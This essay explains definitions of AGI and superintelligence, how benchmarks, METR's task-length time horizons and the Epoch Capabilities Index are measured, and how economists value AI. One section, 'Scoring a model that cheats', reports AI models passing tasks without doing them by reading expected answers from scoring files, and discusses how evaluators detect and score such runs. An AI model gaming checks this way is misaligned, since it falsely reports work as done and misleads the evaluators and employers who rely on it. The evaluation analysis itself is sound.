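# Benchmark trends toward artificial general intelligence and the economic value of reaching it

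## AGI, benchmarks and economic value: the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most cognitive tasks, rather than at a single one such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Several large AI companies say they are trying to build it. People mostly judge how near it is by looking at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare AI systems, and they use economic models to estimate what it would be worth. Published estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades from now, and estimates of its value range from a modest rise in productivity to many times today's world output. A fair part of this variation comes from people using the same words for different things.

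### What counts as AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from military analysis. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the arms races that self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reproduces his definition in its overview *AGI*: "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud also expected wage labour to stop being an organising principle of the world once such technologies arrived.

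*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of that paper. The book's definition emphasized learning. An AGI would have some self-understanding and self-control, and could learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when its makers built it. Legg and Goertzel spread a simpler definition among computer scientists, in which an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

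OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Paid work is an attractive yardstick because it already has a price. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also worry that a system could be fully able to do a job but never be given it, for legal or social reasons. AGI remains part of OpenAI's mission, and the company's *Our principles* repeats the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. However, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis away from AGI and toward the question of who holds power.

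Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to replace a single threshold for AGI with a grid. Its axes are performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The performance percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

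| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people hired online for small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
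| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none; this cell is superintelligence |

The right-hand column lists systems that newer models have long since replaced. The grid itself has held up better, and it makes other people's definitions comparable. Morris and colleagues place Legg's at "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's nearer "Exceptional AGI". To count as general, a system must handle most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It does not need a body, and it does not need to be in use anywhere, because the researchers require only a demonstrated ability. They did not supply a test, and they left open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass, beyond a guess that the share is very high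 but below 100%. Placing a current model on the grid therefore requires judgement.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Imagine a system called Clerk that works through a keyboard and a screen and performs at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on 90% of cognitive tasks. It drafts letters, reconciles accounts and learns new software from the manual, but about every hour it stops for a person to check its work. Clerk is an AGI by Legg's description and looks like a Competent one on the grid. It doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a system that needs hourly checks isn't "highly autonomous" and 40% of skilled workers still do the job better.

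Now suppose its makers remove the hourly check and raise Clerk to the 99th percentile in every office job it already knows, but these changes leave it unable to learn anything new. It might well pass the charter's test, at least if "economically valuable work" means desk work, as Morris and colleagues suspect because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. On their grid, though, it would no longer count as general.

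Even when the tasks are settled, a definition of AGI still needs to specify which humans to compare against. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that the company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a random person or some average of humanity. They also call these definitions political instruments, arguing that each company's wording steers outsiders toward measuring what the company wants to be judged on. That seems a little strong for Google DeepMind's grid, which states its percentiles explicitly, but it is a fair warning about the one-line definitions.

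The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to reflect a considered view about technology. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to how the survey framed its questions.

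### Superintelligence

Bostrom (1998) gave the classic definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

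*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, also uses organisations as the yardstick. It requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outdo them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and with good enough tools they could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

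All these definitions exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which are superhuman in a single domain, but they still cover a wide range of ability. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that only matched experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. The usual sense, AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly all cognitive fields, lies between that and their own higher bar. A forecast of "superintelligence" might therefore mean one extraordinarily able mind or the equivalent of an entire research field, and these would have very different economic consequences.

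### How a benchmark works

A hypothetical benchmark might have 500 arithmetic word problems, each with one correct number as its answer. A model answers all 500, a program compares its answers with the key, and the score is the percentage that match. A legal memo is harder to grade because it has no answer key, so the tester has to pay experts or trust another model to grade it, and graders disagree.

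A score of 80% means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the conditions to be identical for people and machines, including the instructions, the answer format and the tools. Suppose a broad sample of adults averages 70% on the 500 problems and accountants average 95%. The model at 80% is then above human level by the first baseline and well below it by the second.

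Researchers differ on which people an AI system should be compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues, who would test ten cognitive faculties separately, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice affects the result. For example, a model that translates about as well as an average professional translator could far outperform most adults in that sample.

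A score may also not reflect the ability in the benchmark's title. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. If all 500 problems follow the same few templates, a model may have learned the templates and very little about arithmetic.

Three more terms come up often. The first is saturation, which happens when the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. If they score 97%, 98% and 98% on the word problems, for example, a handful of errors in the answer key could change their order. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Saturation makes trend lines hard to interpret, because the line flattens near 100% whether or not the models have stopped improving.

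Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If someone posts a benchmark's answers online and a developer later collects that page for training, the model may recall answers that it could not have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used benchmarks. The standard defence is to keep the questions private, and some benchmarks add new ones every month.

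The harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. A model that gets long multiplication wrong when it must answer at once may get it right when the harness lets it use a calculator. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for this to concluding that a person with a calculator has become more intelligent. They still favour testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and two published scores for the same model can differ widely if the harnesses differ.

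### Four meanings of "value"

Writers on the economics of AI use "value" for at least four quantities, which can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical law firm might pay an AI developer $1,000 a year for a service that drafts contracts, but be willing to pay up to $5,000.

The developer's revenue is $1,000. Revenue is the easiest of these figures to find, but it is larger than profit because the developer still has to pay for its computers and staff. The benefit to the user, here the firm, is the $5,000 the service is worth to it minus the $1,000 price, or $4,000. If the developer gave the service away, its revenue would be zero and the firm's benefit would be the full $5,000.

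Annual output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The subscription is an input to legal services, and clients already cover it in their fees, so statisticians do not add the $1,000 to GDP separately. The effect on GDP depends on what the lawyers do with the hours they save. If they take on more clients, GDP rises, possibly by far more than $1,000, but if they go home early, it barely moves, even though they are better off.

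Present value is what a stream of future income is worth today at a stated discount rate. At a yearly rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ dollars now. A constant sum F that arrives every year forever, starting next year, has a present value of F/r. An extra $1 trillion a year forever is therefore worth $20 trillion today at a rate of 5% and $50 trillion at 2%, a difference due entirely to the discount rate. Comparing the $20 trillion with a single year's GDP mixes a stock with a flow, since the yearly gain is still $1 trillion.

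### Where benchmarks and economics meet

Present value also depends on when the benefits start. If the same $1 trillion a year starts twenty years later, its present value at 5% drops from $20 trillion to about $7.5 trillion. The benchmark-based forecasts of when a capability will arrive therefore matter to its economic value, although economists who estimate that value usually assume the capability has already arrived and work out what follows.

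The date relevant to economic forecasts, however, differs somewhat from the one a benchmark gives. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when businesses ordinarily use it, and when its effects show up in productivity or labour markets. AI researchers typically forecast the first date and economists the third. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

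How long the gap would last is an open question. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both, but the comparison is uneven because the ChatGPT figure measures adoption rather than productivity gains.

Economic definitions of AGI use paid work itself as the test. If AGI means AI that can do most paid work, then a system that qualifies has large economic potential more or less by definition. But this definition is hard to test. A program can mark 500 word problems in seconds, but nobody has a test set that contains most of the world's jobs. Definitions by economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world GDP (METR lists both), don't need a test set, but nobody can use them to confirm AGI until the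 profits or growth have occurred.

Views on when AGI will arrive differ roughly according to what people count as evidence. Some researchers extrapolate the growth in the length of tasks AI can finish, while others combine many benchmarks into one index and project that forward. Others prefer to test general intelligence directly, look for superintelligence with expert exams and unsolved problems, or count the paid work AI can do. Sceptics think benchmark scores are poor evidence of progress toward AGI. Among economists, some argue that AGI would be worth many times today's world output, and others expect modest or slow gains. Much of the disagreement is about whether benchmark gains carry over to real work and which economic estimates best fit the data so far.

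## The case for extending the trend in task length

One way to judge how close AI is to AGI is to measure the length of the tasks it can finish. METR, a testing organisation, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds about half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The horizon has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to roughly a working week for the best models of autumn 2026.

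Task length is measured in hours of skilled work, which have no upper limit and are familiar to anyone who has had a job, whereas most benchmarks report a percentage that stops rising at 100% and has no obvious meaning outside the test. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The argument for extrapolating is that the length of task models can complete has grown exponentially for seven years, so it will probably keep doing so for a while, and that a model that could finish months of skilled work unaided would be close to AGI in the sense of doing most paid desk work.

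### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score. Witkin describes the original 170: 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In an easy task, the model has to give a simple fact from Wikipedia. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes a hard one, in which the model has to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. This takes a specialist about eight hours. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

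METR then pays people to do the tasks. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

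Next, the model attempts every task six times inside a harness that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses the harness beforehand using a separate, smaller set of tasks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. In symbols, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

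P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The slope β measures how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P is 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

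### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon originally estimated at 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope β of about 0.41 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. On a task of nearly ten hours, the odds would be 2 to 3, or a 40% chance.

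The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The odds are 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is 4.60. Dividing that by 0.41 gives a little over 11 doublings, and halving 289 minutes that many times leaves about 7 seconds. Taken literally, this means a model that could do half of all five-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks about as short as reading a sentence or two.

That figure isn't credible. The slope comes from tasks that last minutes and hours, and the calculation extrapolates it over 11 doublings to a range where a few faulty tasks determine the result. If 2% of the short tasks have broken scoring, no model can reach 99% at any length. This is the sort of reason METR gives for not publishing a 99% horizon. It also says it would need many more tasks, most of them so short that it would be hard to time people doing them.

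The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it does over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in this flat range, where a small change in the success rate can change the estimated horizon greatly. The 289-minute estimate is therefore more reliable than the 27-minute one, and there is almost no reason to trust the 7-second estimate.

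### From two seconds to a working week

The table below combines three versions of METR's test. The values for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), for which METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. These values predate a statistical correction METR made in March. The rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR calculates its confidence intervals by recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of the tasks and runs.

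| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
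| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent models have improved faster. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models from 2023 onward and 109 days for those from 2024 onward. On TH1.1, these estimates fell to 131 and 89 days. A doubling time of d days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/d) in a year, so the horizon grows a little over threefold a year if it doubles every seven months and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

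Some of the apparent speed-up in January came from the change of tasks rather than from the models. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but accepts that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

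Fithian's flat stretch is another reason for caution about the 89-day figure. By his analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 or 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts inside the flat stretch. But later gains came entirely above it. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in nine months, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

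METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week.

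The work-week figure is second-hand and round, so "about 40 hours" could easily be off by a factor of two. It fits an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reproduces that estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to dispute that it describes real work. The 3.6 months is a little slower than January's 89 days, but the fit uses different tasks and newer models, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown.

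### Extending the line

The time needed to reach a target task length is D × log₂(target/start), where D is the doubling time and start is the starting horizon. A work-month of about 167 hours is 4.2 times a starting horizon of 40 hours, or about two doublings away. Models would reach it in about 7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 14 months at the older rate of one doubling every 7 months. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and a little over three years at the slower one.

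An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true horizon today is 20 hours and not 40, every date moves later by one doubling, or 3.6 months. Fox makes this argument in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* and advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. An error in the slope matters more because its effect grows the further ahead the forecast extends. The two rates above give dates 7 months apart for the work-month and about 19 months apart for the work-year.

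The method got a fair test in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative by early March, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. If the November reports are right, the horizon reached her 80th percentile weeks before the end of the year.

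The fast trend predicted GPT-6 Astra's result much better than the slow one. Astra was released a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, which had reached 5.3 hours. Doubling every 89 days from there predicts about 48 hours for Astra, while doubling every 196 days predicts about 14. The reported figure is near 40. The comparison is rough because the two models' figures come from different suites, but Astra's would have to be nearly three times too high for the slow trend to be right.

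None of this shows how long the fast rate will last. In its 2025 paper, METR found that straight-line and hyperbolic curves fit the data worse than an exponential. It rejects a curve that levels off because it sees no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, as METR points out, so a ceiling can't show up in the data until models get near it.

Any case for a slowdown therefore has to rest on the causes of the growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year and predicts that it will drop in 2026 or 2027. The post's argument is that developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this takes up a sizable share of all their computing, they can't keep multiplying it as quickly.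 The argument seems sensible, but a 3.6-month doubling is still tenfold a year, so the drop had not appeared by November 2026.

### Long tasks and the people who time them

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate. TH1.1 raised the number of these tasks to 31 and cut the ratio to 2.3. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval was wider, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that the staff were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy".

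METR has not disputed this objection. It wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded to the problem with TH2. Cotra had doubted that her colleagues could make software tasks long enough to keep up through the end of the year, and the full title of November's post still includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

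Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. The effect on the trend depends on the pattern of errors in those estimates. If every estimate is twice the true time, correcting them halves all the horizons but leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the estimates are right at 1 hour but rise gradually to twice the true time at 40 hours, a measured gain from 1 hour to 40 was really a gain from 1 hour to 20, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes about 4.4 months. An error of that size would change the projected dates, but the rate of growth would still be well above the old one.

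Witkin's main objection is that the engineers who attempted the tasks were too few, and too concentrated in one social circle, to represent software engineers in general. The team behind the software tasks recruited 140 engineers, mostly through METR employees' professional networks, and METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more.

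The point about sample size is right, so the time for any single task could be quite inaccurate. The point about pay is weaker, because Witkin also describes bonuses on top of the hourly pay. Each successful tester got half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest got an additional full hourly rate times that average. On a task that averages four hours, at $75 an hour, the fastest tester would earn $675 for finishing in three hours, while another who succeeded in six would earn $600. The scheme therefore doesn't simply reward slowness, though a tester who doesn't expect to be fastest might still dawdle.

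METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. The testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, whereas a professional would already know it. METR therefore suggests interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

Witkin also raises contamination. He confirmed 35 of the 46 families of software tasks in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. A model may have memorised some of these answers, which would inflate its horizon. Memorisation would produce the trend as well only if it increased from each model to the next. This is possible, but Witkin's count doesn't show it.

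### Scoring a model that cheats

A model sometimes passes a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer in the scoring files. METR searches the runs for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review what it finds. METR must still decide how to score a cheating run, and for a strong model this choice can affect the result as much as everything else in the measurement.

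Suppose a model attempts 100 runs on 16-hour tasks. It passes 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. If METR counts the cheating runs as successes, the success rate is 60%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 32 hours with Opus 4.5's slope. If METR counts them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is about 8 hours. If METR drops them, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the horizon is about 16 hours.

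Counting cheating as failure fits what an employer cares about, because the work isn't done. But a model that found a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, so this rule can understate its ability. Dropping the runs avoids having to count them as successes or failures, but it biases the result if the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't do. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave three values, depending on how it scored the cheating. A single point on the graph would have hidden this scoring choice, which is unrelated to the length of the tasks.

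### Half the time, and mostly in software

Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responds to the alarm in May 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview's task length of 16 hours at 50% success. He accepts that Mythos is very good at coding but considers 50% a low bar, since reliability has been the central weakness of generative AI. He is right that the task suite still had room to measure improvement at higher success rates. At 80%, Mythos managed tasks of about 4 hours.

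METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar path. If so, a stricter standard delays each milestone by a fixed time. For Mythos, the gap between 4 and 16 hours is two doublings, or about 7 months at the recent rate. But the two horizons don't always rise together from model to model. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

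As Marcus says, there is no series of time horizons at 95% or 99% reliability to extend. Fitted curves don't give reliable estimates of them either. A curve fitted through Mythos's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, more than 80 times the 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, although Mythos's 50% horizon is only about three times as long as Opus 4.5's.

Marcus also objects that the graph covers software, not general intelligence. Witkin adds that even the software tasks are unrealistic. They are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no other people. METR rated its original tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model up to early 2025 succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models are now far behind current ones, but METR accepts that its tasks are less messy than most paid work.

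METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field lags software by a factor of 100 but improves at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four if they double every 7 months. The extrapolation to AGI depends on this lag staying roughly constant. METR's own November tests found that models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Naam uses such company data to argue that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is widening. If so, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend would give dates that are too early.

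## The case for a single capability index, and the dates forecast from it

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks. A capability index is broader because it combines a model's scores on many benchmarks in maths, science, coding and other subjects into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results appear.

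Single benchmarks cover too narrow a range of ability to show long-run trends. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although the second was much better. Its later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks can place all four models on one scale. The case for AGI soon is that the best score on such an index has climbed quickly since 2024, and that the pace of progress at one leading company now seems to have doubled.

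### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve METR uses, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point.

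A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also calculates a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

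In August 2025, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice maths competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, while the smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath. Suppose nano never took OTIS Mock AIME, and assume a slope of 0.2 for both benchmarks. The distance between a model and a benchmark is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, divided by the slope.

- For mini on the competition, the log odds are 1.27, so mini is 6.3 points above that benchmark's difficulty.
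- For mini on FrontierMath, they are −1.45, so mini is 7.2 points below. FrontierMath is therefore about 13.6 points harder than the competition.
- For nano on FrontierMath, they are −2.44, so nano is 12.2 points below. That puts it 5 points below mini and 1.4 points above the competition's difficulty.

The formula then predicts that nano would score 57% on a competition it never took. Mini is the only model with scores on both benchmarks, so an error in its scores would also affect the prediction for nano. If mini's true competition score were 68% rather than 78%, the prediction for nano would fall to 44%.

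Epoch AI publishes a gap of 3.15 points between these two models, not 5. The FrontierMath scores alone would give that gap if the slope were about 0.31. Three scores can't determine the slopes, so the real index needs dozens of models with overlapping results.

### What a point means

The scale's zero and the size of its points are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 30°C isn't twice as hot as 15°C.

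A one-point gain on the index also raises scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

A single index hides some strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photo was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photo benchmark. A highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being excellent in its field. But the index predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

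The assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve worries me less for ranking models than for measuring speed.

If a one-point gain near the top of the index represented a larger increase in capability than a one-point gain lower down, steady growth on the index would mean that capability was accelerating. If it represented a smaller increase, apparent acceleration could be an artefact of the scale.

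There is some reassurance in how the index lines up with time horizons, which METR measures separately. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the models that had both measures:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is in the original units, each worth about 24 ECI points. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of 0.84 units, or 20 ECI points.) GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 167 converts to 3.36 units, for which the formula gives a horizon of 42 hours. METR's reported figure, published almost a year after the formula, is about a work week. The match is partly luck, since the reported figure is so round, but a badly distorted scale would probably have produced a much larger error.

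The index uses only the scores of AI models, so no point on its scale marks human level. It can show how fast models are improving but not how far they are from AGI.

### The frontier since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page on GPT-6 Astra show the best score rising from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (Astra).

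Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at the date that fits best, which was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before that date and by 0.69 units a year (about 16 points) after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates 14 to 15 points a year for the faster period.

On its own, the April 2024 break was weak evidence of acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The break also came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models can't have started it. Later results have made the faster rate more convincing. The frontier rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, whereas growth should have dropped back if the break had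 been a false alarm.

### Anthropic's index and METR's study

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined these scores along with data on training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

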